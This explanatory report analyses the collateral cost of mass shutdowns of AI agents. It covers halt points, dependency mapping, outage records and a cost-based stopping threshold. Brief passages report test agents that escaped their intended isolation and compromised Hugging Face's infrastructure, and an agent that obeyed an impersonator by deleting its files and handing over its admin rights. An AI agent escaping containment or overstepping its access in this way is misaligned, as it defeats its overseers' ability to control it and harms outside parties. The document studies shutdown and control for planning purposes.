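# The collateral cost of shutting down AI agents at scale

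## What a mass shutdown of AI agents is and what it can cost

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work by using tools, accounts or equipment, with little human involvement. Companies, hospitals and government offices use agents to write software, answer customers, pay bills and watch networks for intruders. The provider is the company that runs the AI model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation that uses agents in its own operations. A mass shutdown stops all or a large share of the agents on one model, on one provider or in one economy at the same time. Its collateral cost is the harm it does to people and operations that were not the reason for it.

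A shutdown on this scale has already happened to two models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems. Access came back in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few organisations can have built much on it. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year would probably have done far more damage.

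### Agents and chatbots

In an invented example, a clerk pastes a supplier's invoice into a chatbot and gets text back, perhaps a warning that the total does not match the order. The clerk does everything else, so if the chatbot stops, the clerk loses only its advice. An agent given the same invoice opens the purchasing system, finds the order, checks the delivery record, writes to the supplier about the discrepancy, enters the payment in the ledger and schedules the bank transfer for Friday. If it stops after the ledger entry but before scheduling the transfer, the company's books show a payment that was never sent.

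The two main parts of an agent are a model, which only produces output, and a conventional program, which holds the passwords and digital keys and turns that output into action. Perez points out that when a model outputs a request to send an email, the email isn't sent until the program with access to the account carries out the request. Revoking the program's passwords or cutting its connections therefore works whatever the model outputs. But the model and the program usually run on servers that belong to different firms, so different people have to stop each one.

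### How much to stop, and who can stop it

"Shutting down the agents" can mean anything from ending one task to halting most of the automated work in a country.

| What stops | Who can stop it | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The deployer | Whoever was waiting for that piece of work |
| One deployer's agents | The deployer, or a provider that closes its account | One organisation and the people it serves |
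| One model | The provider, on its own decision or on a government's order | Every deployer whose agents call that model |
| One provider | The provider, on its own decision or on a government's order | Every deployer with no second provider ready |
| All providers | No single actor | Most of the economy's agents |

Deployers can already buy tools for the small end of this range. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even against an agent that tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim. The wrong person could also give the order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over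 its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A provider can withdraw a model quickly. In the June case, according to a news report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. If a deployer's program can switch to another model, its agents may then carry on with little interruption. That is welcome if the withdrawn model was at fault, but not if the fault lay in the program or its permissions. A developer can't withdraw a model in this way if anyone can download its trained weights, because the copies run on machines the developer doesn't control, and each deployer has to stop its own copies.

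Nobody can stop all providers with one decision. Perez finds that developers, deployers and infrastructure operators can each halt part of an agent system, but that no actor, public or private, has both the means and the authority to halt the whole. The closest real case was an accident. On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which belong to three different companies, were all down at once. Outages are common, but one that hits all three together is unusual, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the companies identified no common cause, so the failures may have coincided by chance or come from an unnoticed shared dependency. The difference matters to a deployer who plans to switch providers when one fails, because two providers will seldom fail together by chance,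 but a shared dependency could take out both every time it fails.

### Six places to halt a running agent

Whoever orders a shutdown also has to choose where to apply it. Perez identifies six places, and a shutdown at any one of them is only partial.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No further output | Instructions already issued | Provider |
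| The interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses that tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops there | The model, for all its other users; the program can also restart elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program, with calls to tools already under way | Provider |
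| The processors | The model has nothing to run on | Earlier actions and their effects; current export controls cover buying chips, not operating them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment goes dark | Everything outside it | Utility or data centre |

If the agent in the invoice example has scheduled the transfer and the provider halts the model on Thursday evening, the money still leaves on Friday because the instruction is already in the bank's queue. If the deployer instead revokes the agent's access to the bank, a program with access to a company card may still pay that way. Shutting down the program's server prevents this, at least until someone or something starts the program on another machine. In all three cases, the email to the supplier has already gone out. Stopping an agent at any of these points doesn't undo the messages, orders, payments or changes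 to records it has already made.

The number of bystanders affected also depends on the site of the shutdown. Halting the program's server affects one deployer, while halting the model affects every deployer that uses it, including those whose agents were behaving properly. Cutting the power stops whatever else shares the equipment, and Perez warns that it may destroy the logs that investigators would need. The choice of site therefore determines much of the collateral damage, however long the shutdown lasts.

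Controlling AI agents through the processors they run on is still mostly a proposal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested chips that work only with a valid licence, an idea that Axios lists as the proposed ultimate kill switch. If these licences expired, the chips would stop working until somebody renewed the licences. That would help against an agent that evades ordinary controls, but a missed renewal could itself cause a mass shutdown.

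The count of six is incomplete. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components. About 700 of them then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez treats the channel between the agents as another place to intervene, one that none of the laws and standards he surveyed addresses.

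### Three kinds of collateral cost

Lost output is the easiest loss to see. Invoices go unprocessed, code goes unwritten, and customers wait on hold. The loss grows with the length of the shutdown, but the organisation can often recover some of it later by working through the backlog.

Harm from work left half-done, by contrast, arises at the moment of stopping, so even a one-minute shutdown can cause it. In a hypothetical hospital, an agent replaces one drug with another by cancelling the old prescription and then entering the new one. If the agent is stopped between the two steps, the patient has no prescription for either drug, and the screen may show no sign of a problem. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Plant operators therefore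 shut the process down in a fixed order. An agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. This takes time, during which the danger that prompted the stop continues.

The remaining damage comes from stopping agents whose job was to prevent harm. Suppose a bank uses agents to screen 40,000 card payments an hour, of which one in 500 is fraudulent. That makes 80 fraudulent payments an hour. If the agents catch three-quarters of them, at an average of $200 each, they prevent $12,000 in losses an hour. When the agents stop, the bank can let every payment through and lose that sum, or more once criminals notice. It can instead refuse every payment it cannot check, and 40,000 purchases an hour will fail. Either way, the damage falls largely on people who have never heard of the agents. A count of the work the agents perform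 would not include the harm they had been preventing.

The June withdrawal had this kind of cost. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, who valued it for its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. When the order ended everyone's access, this group lost a defensive tool.

### How far operations relied on agents in late 2026

The available figures show fast growth, but they mostly measure things related to dependence on agents rather than dependence itself. In November 2026, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity itself. The estimate combines chip sales with an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing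 how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It measures how much hardware could run agents, but some of that hardware may be doing other work or sitting idle.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI agents could run at once. This memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make, so they calculated how many chips it allows and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They arrived at tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as roughly 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye say demand may not keep up, which could lead to a glut.

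Researchers at OpenAI have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But these researchers build agents for a living, so their use is a poor guide to use in hospitals or tax offices.

These spending and capacity figures don't measure dependence, meaning what would fail, and how soon, if the agents stopped. Of two hypothetical firms that each spend $50,000 a month on agents, one that uses them to draft marketing copy could manage without them for two weeks with only minor complaints, while one that uses them to screen payments would be in trouble within the hour. The figures also leave out whether anyone on the staff still knows how to do the work, or whether an older system could take over. The growth in capacity is a reason to expect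 that dependence is rising, but each deployer has to find out for itself how much its own dependence has risen.

### The assumptions behind "just switch it off"

Switching off a computer that is causing harm is often good advice. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI failures could grow into catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept this for a model on known infrastructure. They note that the advice assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These conditions can hold where a system has clear boundaries and its operators have tested the shutdown procedure. They become doubtful when a problem builds gradually, when several components contribute to it, or when essential services need the system to keep running.

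Underneath lies a distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. The Friday transfer that goes out after the model has halted is a small case of it. To list what the ability to intervene depends on, Sienicki and Sienicki write

C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

where C is the capacity to intervene, L the ability to locate the process, O how observable its behaviour is, A the availability of someone with effective authority, I the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts, D the dependence of important functions on the system, and B the independent fallback capacity. They give no formula for f and no way to score the terms, so the expression works as a checklist and cannot rank one organisation against another. Its useful feature is that D and B appear at all. An organisation can hold the switch and the legal right to use it and still be unable to act, because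 it has nothing to put in the agents' place. Nor is more redundancy always better. A spare copy may keep a service alive during a shutdown, but if the copy shares the fault, it is one more thing to stop.

Anyone who has to order a shutdown, or prepare for one, needs to know whether the hazard can be interrupted without creating a greater one. The answer depends partly on how likely and how grave the hazard is. A stopping threshold addresses this by setting the probability of serious harm above which a shutdown is worth its collateral cost. The answer also depends on what is stopped. Suppose the invented bank discovers that its screening agents are leaking customer data through an outside service. Halting the model would prevent new leaks, but it would also end the fraud screening. Cutting the agents' connection to that one service might stop the leaks and leave the screening in place, provided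 the program has no other way to send the data out.

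## Finding out what would stop working

The blast radius of an agent, a model or a provider is everything that stops or degrades, directly or through other systems, when somebody stops it. A deployer can work it out in advance, in five steps:

1. List the agents and what each has permission to do.
2. Record what feeds each agent and what it feeds.
3. Trace indirect dependence through suppliers.
4. Mark the components that share a model, a provider or a cloud.
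5. Note how long each function can be absent before serious harm begins.

A hypothetical firm handles card payments for small shops. It has three agents, all running on the same model. One screens payments for fraud, another reconciles the firm's ledger with the bank's records each day, and a third answers customers' messages. If the screening agent stops, the firm plans to hold each doubtful payment until an outside identity-check service confirms who is paying. The firm regards this service as its backup.

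### Listing the agents and their connections

The entry for each agent should list its owner, the model it calls, the machine its program runs on, and every account and key the program holds. Many IT departments already keep a database of their equipment and software, but Capgemini, a consultancy, warns that such a database may have no place for an agent's model version, permissions, tools and dependencies. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key, so that the owner can tell which one is running up charges. Separate keys also help in a shutdown, because if five agents share a key, the logs don't show which of them made a call, and revoking the key stops all five.

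Logs show which of its permissions an agent actually uses. Guy Bourgault of the services firm Concentrix tells IT Brew that he compares an agent's last 60 days of activity with what its owners assume it does. Sixty days is a sensible start, but that window could miss an agent that prepares a quarterly tax return. Some dependencies never appear in the logs. If a shift manager reads an agent's summary every morning before deciding how many people to call in, staffing depends on that agent, and the only way to find out is to ask the manager.

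### Suppliers and shared components

A supplier can depend on the same model as its customer without the customer knowing, so the payments firm has to ask the identity-check service which models and clouds it uses, and which suppliers those depend on. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek's note for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, gives a longer list for each important use, including the model vendor, the cloud and region, the sign-in service, the data store, the network path and the DNS service, which translates internet names into machine addresses.

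Two suppliers with different names may fail together. In June 2025 a bad policy update disrupted many Google Cloud services for about three hours. The network company Cloudflare then lost several services for two hours and 28 minutes, because one of its storage products relied on outside storage that failed in the Google incident. Tauschek observes that a customer who bought from both companies did not have independent suppliers.

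Two services are much less likely to be down at the same time if they fail independently. According to the Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for its Claude interface over the 90 days to late April 2026. At that rate, a service is down 0.95% of the time, or 83 hours a year. Two such services that fail independently are both down 0.0095 × 0.0095 of the time, or about 47 minutes a year. If a shared component causes all the failures, both are down for the full 83 hours.

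Competing AI providers can also share a supplier. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 processors. SpaceX's AI arm makes Grok, a competitor to Claude, so deployers that use both now rely on SpaceX for at least some of the computing behind each. Elon Musk has reserved the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, which *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) calls a new supply-chain risk. Losing Colossus 1 would probably slow Claude down or force rationing rather than stop it, because Anthropic also runs Claude on capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

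### How long each function can be absent

The person who runs a function should set its time limit, because the IT department seldom sees the consequences of losing it. The payments firm arrives at these limits:

| Function | What it needs | When serious harm begins |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | The payment feed, and either the screening agent or the identity check | After 2 hours |
| Ledger reconciliation | The reconciliation agent and the bank's statement file | At the end of the working day, 6 p.m. |
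| Customer messages | The message agent and the customer database | After 3 days |

Reconciliation must be finished by 6 p.m., so the hour of the shutdown matters. The firm has eight hours to find another way to do it if the agent stops at 10 a.m., but only one if it stops at 5 p.m. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) lists each customer's peak hours among the factors that determined how badly a cloud outage hurt it.

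### Computing the blast radius

These records can be turned into a dependency graph, in which each agent, model, supplier, data source and business function is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that B needs A. The quickest estimate of the blast radius is every node that can be reached from the stopped one by following arrows through any number of steps. Anything outside that set is safe, provided the graph is complete. But this method treats every function as if it needed all its inputs, so it would count fraud screening as lost whenever the screening agent stopped, even with a working backup.

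A better calculation gives each node one of two rules. An "all" node fails when any of its inputs fails, and an "any" node fails only when every one of its inputs has failed. Nodes without inputs fail only if somebody stops them. Let F₀ be the set of nodes that somebody has deliberately stopped. Each further round is then

Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ ∪ {"all" nodes with at least one input in Fₖ} ∪ {"any" nodes with every input in Fₖ}

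The calculation ends when a round adds no nodes to the set. Nodes never leave the set, so it can't take more rounds than there are nodes, and a short script can handle thousands of nodes. A function whose rule mixes "all" and "any" needs a helper node. For example, fraud screening requires the payment feed and either the screening agent or the identity service, so the firm adds an "any" node called "a working check", fed by the agent and the identity service. Fraud screening is then an "all" node, fed by the payment feed and "a working check".

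Suppose the provider withdraws the model at 10 a.m. On the firm's map, the first round adds the three agents to the list of what stops working. The next round adds reconciliation and customer messages. "A working check" stays off the list because the identity service is still up, so fraud screening keeps running too. The first serious harm comes at 6 p.m., when the ledger doesn't balance.

However, the identity service uses the same model to compare customers' photographs with their passports, and it has never told its clients. The true graph therefore has one more arrow, from the model to the identity service. The three agents and the identity service now fail in the first round. "A working check" has then lost both inputs, so it fails in the next round. Fraud screening fails in the round after that, and serious harm begins at noon.

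| What stops at 10 a.m. | First serious harm on the firm's map | First serious harm in fact |
|---|---|---|
| The screening agent | None | None |
| The identity service | None | None |
| The model | 6 p.m., reconciliation | Noon, fraud screening |

The firm could test the backup every week by switching off its screening agent, and the backup would work every time. The backup would fail only if the model itself stopped, which is when the firm would need it most. The firm should therefore run the calculation separately for each thing that somebody might stop. If the identity service used a different model from the same provider, for instance, it would survive the loss of one model but not of the provider.

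The same runs show which shared components the firm depends on most. For each component, the firm can record how many functions fail with it and which time limit comes first. Losing the model stops three functions, the first of which reaches its time limit after two hours, while losing the customer database stops one function, which has a limit of three days. If the firm can afford to make only one component less critical, it should choose the model.

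The two rules also treat every node as either working or failed, but real services often keep running with too little capacity. If the firm needs 900 identity checks an hour and the backup service can do only 300, the backup is inadequate even if it runs on its own model. The firm can add a third rule that such a node fails when its surviving inputs can't carry the load.

### What real outages revealed

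On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled Windows computers around the world. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). Yet the outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list and about three-quarters of the top health organisations and banks (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). The incident lasted for days, grounding planes and closing businesses (Gorelick, 2024).

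The $5.4 billion is an estimate of direct losses that leaves out Microsoft. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put average losses at between $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. Neowin reported that the firm's chief executive thought the worldwide total could reach $15 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and modelled the losses within days, so its figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. The outage's reach is better established, and it shows why the number of machines, or agents, is a poor measure of dependence. When a whole industry uses one product, a fault in that product also makes customers lose their alternatives, since a stranded passenger can't easily switch to another airline that has the same fault.

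The October 2025 failure of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, is the best-documented example of how an outage spreads. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of an automated program that maintained internet addresses in the company's Northern Virginia region. One copy, running late, overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database service DynamoDB with no address. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual machines relied on the database for regular checks on its servers, and it now had so many checks to redo that they expired faster than it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. New machines came up without working network connections, and a health-monitoring system then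 took healthy equipment out of service. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

Several of the links AWS describes would have been hard to find on an ordinary map. Machines that were already running kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones, so a deployer may need to map what an agent needs to start separately from what it needs to keep running. Some customers in every other region couldn't query their data because a defect made the software look up user groups in Virginia. AWS's support centre failed over to another region as designed, but a different system then locked out legitimate users. Some customers also couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their machines. A deployer that had planned to stop its agents from that console might have been unable to, which is a reason to include the stopping mechanism on the map.

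CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated that the AWS outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, over 2,000 of them large (Asia Insurance Post, *Insurance loss estimated for outage at AWS*, 2025). The outage disrupted ChatGPT, among other services, Tauschek notes. Parametrix put the loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million (Claims Journal, *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M*, 2025), a fifteenfold range that is of little use to anyone budgeting for the next outage. The total number of hours lost doesn't help much either, because critical cloud downtime fell from 244.8 hours in 2024 to 175.3 in 2025, the year of the AWS failure, according to Jain's *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence* (2026).

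### Outages at AI providers

The AI companies publish shorter accounts and no estimates of what their customers lost. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, two incident write-ups by OpenAI, and two reports on the overlapping outages of September 3, 2026: Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

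| Date | Service | Duration | Cause given by the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2, 2025 | Claude | 2 h 30 min | An error at an upstream provider | Anthropic |
| July 23, 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex, OpenAI's interface for programs | 6 h 42 min | Network maintenance at an infrastructure provider | OpenAI |
| July 25, 2026 | The same three | 51 min, then 34 min | An incompatible configuration update | OpenAI |
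| Sept 3, 2026 | Claude | 2 h 50 min | An infrastructure issue | Tauschek, Xinhua |
| Sept 3, 2026 | Grok | 3 h 37 min | An outage at a data centre in Memphis | Ticong, Xinhua |
| Sept 3, 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex | 2 h 12 min | A routing error | Tauschek, Xinhua |

In both July incidents, OpenAI's chatbot, its coding agent and the interface that other companies' programs call had problems at the same time. A firm that ran its agents through the interface and planned for staff to take over by hand in ChatGPT could have lost both the agents and their substitute at once. Other people's products were also affected. On September 3, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a service notice from Duke University's IT office, warned of disruption to any application that relied on OpenAI's models.

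One possible link between the September outages is SpaceX. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic leases a SpaceX data centre and had trouble the same morning, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* notes that the timing roughly fits. Neither company has confirmed a link, and a link wouldn't account for OpenAI's routing error. The overlap could also be chance, though that would be somewhat unlikely. If three providers each fail independently 0.95% of the time, all three are down together for about 27 seconds a year, or about four minutes if every failure falls in the same eight hours of the day. By Ticong's count, the three incidents overlapped for 93 minutes. That count uses the companies' incident times, which include periods when many users had no trouble, and the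 other two providers may fail more often than Claude did. Even so, a firm that relies on both Claude and Grok would be wise to map them as sharing a dependency until a supplier rules it out.

Accidental outages are an imperfect guide to a deliberate shutdown. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which studied incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in the company's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents and found that engineers resolved many of them by rerouting traffic, rebalancing machines or adding capacity. Those fixes don't work after a deliberate shutdown, because every copy of the model is off and the provider isn't trying to restore it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted more than two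 weeks, while every AI outage in the table ended within seven hours. None of those outages was long enough for the payments firm to reach its three-day limit for customer messages.

### How the map goes wrong

An inventory of agents goes out of date faster than an inventory of servers. Somebody can move an agent to another model or give it a new tool in a few minutes, without buying anything or asking the IT department. Rebuilding the list from keys and logs every week catches many of these changes, while an annual questionnaire misses most of them.

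Staff also set up agents that nobody has registered. Say an accountant at the payments firm built an agent to reformat the bank's statement file, using a personal subscription with a different provider. The firm's map shows the file going straight into reconciliation. If that provider's service stops, reconciliation fails, even though the firm doesn't think it uses that provider. The firm may find such agents by checking expense claims, network traffic to AI providers and the list of outside programs with access to company email. Asking staff can also work if they don't expect to be punished for the answer.

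Suppliers are harder to check because the firm can't inspect their systems. Some treat their choice of model as a trade secret, and some don't know what their own suppliers use. The model providers don't set a good example either. OpenAI, in its account of July 23, and Anthropic, in its account of October 2025, each blamed another company without naming it. The payments firm can ask for disclosure, and for notice of changes, when a contract comes up for renewal. Until then, if a supplier hasn't disclosed its model, the firm can run the calculation twice, first assuming that the supplier is independent and then that it uses the same model. For the identity service, the first calculation gives eight hours and the second gives two, and the firm should prepare for two.

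Other links exist only during a crisis. In the July 23 outage, the infrastructure provider had already restored its network when its automatic defences against attack traffic began dropping OpenAI's data, causing a second wave of failures. Agents could add many more such links. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with an openly fictional disaster in which companies' agents respond to an outage by renting servers elsewhere, and agents at the other clouds mistake the surge in demand for a cyberattack and shut customers out. Tauschek raises a milder and more likely version, in which programs that have lost one provider keep retrying and overload the next. A map drawn during normal operation would show no link between two competing providers, even though one may appear during an outage.

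### Testing the map with a planned outage

The firm can check its map for missing dependencies by switching something off on purpose and seeing what fails unexpectedly. Engineers call this a game day, and Tauschek recommends disabling a model provider, a cloud region, a sign-in service or a network route in turn. Ticong suggests removing the primary model from a workflow and seeing whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their instructions or waiting for an engineer.

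The payments firm might block all its traffic to the model's provider for 45 minutes on a quiet Tuesday, well inside the two-hour limit for fraud screening, with someone ready to call off the test. It might then repeat the test with every other AI provider it can identify, including those it doesn't think it uses. When it blocks the accountant's provider, the statement file doesn't arrive, and the firm discovers the unregistered agent.

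But this test would miss the most dangerous dependency on the map, the identity service's reliance on the model. The service reaches the model through its own account, so it keeps working when the firm blocks its own traffic, and the firm is falsely reassured that its backup works. To test this dependency, the firm needs the supplier to cut off a test copy of the service from the model while the firm sends that copy sample payments. If the supplier refuses, the firm can look up when the model's provider was down and check its own records for slow or failed identity checks in those hours. One match could be a coincidence or a sign of a shared cloud, but matches in three or four separate outages would be hard to explain without a common dependency.

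A 45-minute test also can't show failures that take longer to appear. In the AWS outage, some data-analysis machines stopped working only as their login credentials expired, and AWS didn't finish restoring them until the early morning of October 21, more than a day after the database recovered. Functions with longer limits can be tested for longer. The payments firm can leave its message agent off for a day and still be two days from serious harm.

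The test should include switching everything back on. In February 2017 an AWS operator mistakenly removed too many servers from a storage service. Recovery took more than four hours, partly because, according to Tauschek, nobody had fully restarted those systems in years.

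## Estimating the cost and deciding when a shutdown is worth it

A dependency map shows which functions would fail and when each failure starts to do serious harm. Whoever has to weigh a shutdown against the danger that prompts it also needs to know what those failures would cost. For a stop of T hours, a first estimate of the collateral cost is

C = T × (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) + R + I

where vᵢ is the value that function i produces in an hour, uᵢ is the share of it that no fallback covers, R is the cost of restarting, and I is irreversible harm, such as a death or a customer's bankruptcy. From here on, C means the collateral cost and not the capacity to intervene, for which Sienicki and Sienicki used the same letter.

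The invented payments firm might fill in the formula like this for a withdrawal of its model:

| Function | Value per hour | Share no fallback covers | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | $4,000 | 75% | $3,000 |
| Ledger reconciliation | $400 | 50% | $200 |
| Customer messages | $600 | 50% | $300 |

An eight-hour stop then costs 8 × $3,500, or $28,000, in lost value. The firm adds $12,000 for checking half-finished payments and $20,000 for shops that leave and don't come back, for a total of $60,000. An error in the map would make this total wrong. If the firm still believed that the identity-check service was independent of the model and would cover 90% of the screening, it would estimate the lost value at $7,200, about a quarter of the true amount.

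The estimate should include losses to people outside the firm. For example, if the firm holds back a shop's takings overnight and the shop can't pay its supplier, that loss should count even though it never appears in the firm's accounts. When work is only postponed, only part of its value should count as lost, since an answer that arrives a day late is usually worth almost as much.

A provider or a government has to add up the estimates of many deployers, and the sum can be wrong in either direction. It is too high if two deployers count the same failed sale. It is too low if every deployer assumes it can hire the same temporary staff or switch to the same rival model.

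### How the cost grows with time

The formula uses the same cost for every hour, which is rarely realistic. *A flexible framework for modeling customer damage functions for power outages*, a method from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), sorts costs by whether they vary with the length of the outage and whether they come from perishable stock. The payments firm has costs of each kind. It has to check half-finished payments even after a one-minute stop, and its fraud losses grow with every hour. The penalty for an unbalanced ledger is like the loss of food in a broken freezer, because it is zero up to a certain point, in this case 6 p.m., and large afterwards.

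Several things make a long stop cost more than its length suggests. Staff who cover for the agents get tired, criminals notice that nobody is screening payments, and more functions pass their time limits. Queues also build up, and doubling the length of a stop can quadruple the total time customers wait. Suppose 100 customer messages arrive every hour and the restarted agent can answer 125. Only 25 answers an hour go towards the backlog, so each hour of shutdown takes four hours to clear. After a two-hour stop, 200 messages are waiting and the queue lasts ten hours, including the stop, so customers wait 1,000 hours in total (half of 200 × 10). After a four-hour stop, 400 messages are waiting and the queue lasts 20 hours, so customers wait 4,000 hours.

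A better estimate therefore lets v and u change from hour to hour and lets R and I grow with T. It also needs a separate figure for each plausible length of shutdown, since whoever orders a shutdown seldom knows how long it will last.

### What electricity planners do

Electricity planners have long had to estimate what outages cost. Their measure is the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted but didn't get. For Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), a consultancy surveyed electricity customers in Texas on behalf of the state's main grid operator. It gave each respondent eight hypothetical outages that differed in season, starting time, length, type of day and whether customers were warned. It worked out what households would pay to avoid an outage, and asked businesses to estimate what one would cost them.

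The results below are for an outage on a weekday afternoon without warning. The last column is Brattle's figure multiplied by the length of the outage, for customers who together would have used a steady one megawatt.

| Length of outage | Cost per megawatt-hour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35,685 | $35,685 |
| 2 hours | $21,326 | $42,652 |
| 4 hours | $13,340 | $53,360 |
| 8 hours | $10,435 | $83,480 |
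| 16 hours | $13,581 | $217,296 |

The cost of a power outage rises more slowly than its duration for the first eight hours, because much of the damage occurs when the power fails. An eight-hour outage costs only 2.3 times as much as a one-hour outage. Between eight and 16 hours, the cost rises faster than the duration, and doubling the length multiplies the cost by 2.6. Businesses account for this change, since the cost to households keeps rising more slowly than the duration. The cost of shutting down agents could well follow the same curve, jumping in the first minute, rising slowly while fallbacks hold, and then rising steeply once they fail, at a point that would depend on the deployer.

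The survey also shows how a single average can mislead. A one-hour outage costs households $3,964 per megawatt-hour and small businesses $666,907. Brattle explains that small businesses report moderate losses but use very little electricity, so their loss per megawatt-hour is very high. An average cost per agent-hour would hide a similar gap between agents that screen for fraud and agents that write marketing copy.

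The Texas regulator adopted Brattle's analysis in August 2024 for use in planning, according to Utility Dive. The estimate is still rough. Only 3% of the invited households in areas with competing electricity retailers completed the survey, and leaving out the large customers connected directly to the transmission network would raise the one-hour figure to $61,394. RMI's *Power Outages Cost More Than We Account For* objects that survey answers are biased and that the measure misses wider effects such as disrupted supply chains. Those effects matter most in long, widespread outages, for which Baik, Hanus and colleagues have developed cost curves that include indirect and societal harm.

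A deployer can borrow the method without the numbers by asking the people who use each function what they would lose if the agents stopped at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday for one hour, eight hours or three days, with and without a day's warning. NREL's *New Customer Damage Function Calculator Estimates Costs of an Electric Grid Outage* describes a similar tool for one building's electricity, which people use to decide whether a backup is worth buying.

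### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that the agents will cause serious harm if they keep running, H the size of that harm, and r the share of it that a shutdown would prevent. Leaving the agents on has an expected cost of pH. Stopping them costs C for certain and leaves the harm that the shutdown fails to prevent, so its expected cost is C + p(1 − r)H. Stopping is cheaper when

C + p(1 − r)H < pH, which simplifies to p × r × H > C

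The stopping threshold is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

p* = C / (rH)

Suppose the harm would be $10 billion and a shutdown would prevent 80% of it, so rH is $8 billion. If few organisations rely on the agents and C is $80 million, the threshold is 1%. If many rely on them and C is $2 billion, the threshold is 25%, and a government that estimates a 10% chance of the harm should leave the agents running. If preparation cuts C to $400 million, the threshold falls to 5% and the same government should shut them down.

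At a threshold of 1%, whoever orders the shutdowns should expect to look wrong often, because on average 99 of every 100 shutdowns at that probability would be false alarms. Those hundred shutdowns would cost $8 billion in total and, on average, prevent $8 billion of harm in the one case where the danger was real.

The formula also assumes that leaving the agents on avoids C, but agents that cause a disaster will often have to be shut down anyway. If the harm would force the same shutdown later, leaving them on costs p(H + C), and the threshold becomes C / (rH + C). For a C of $2 billion, that gives 20% instead of 25%. The correction grows with C, so it matters more for a society that depends heavily on its agents.

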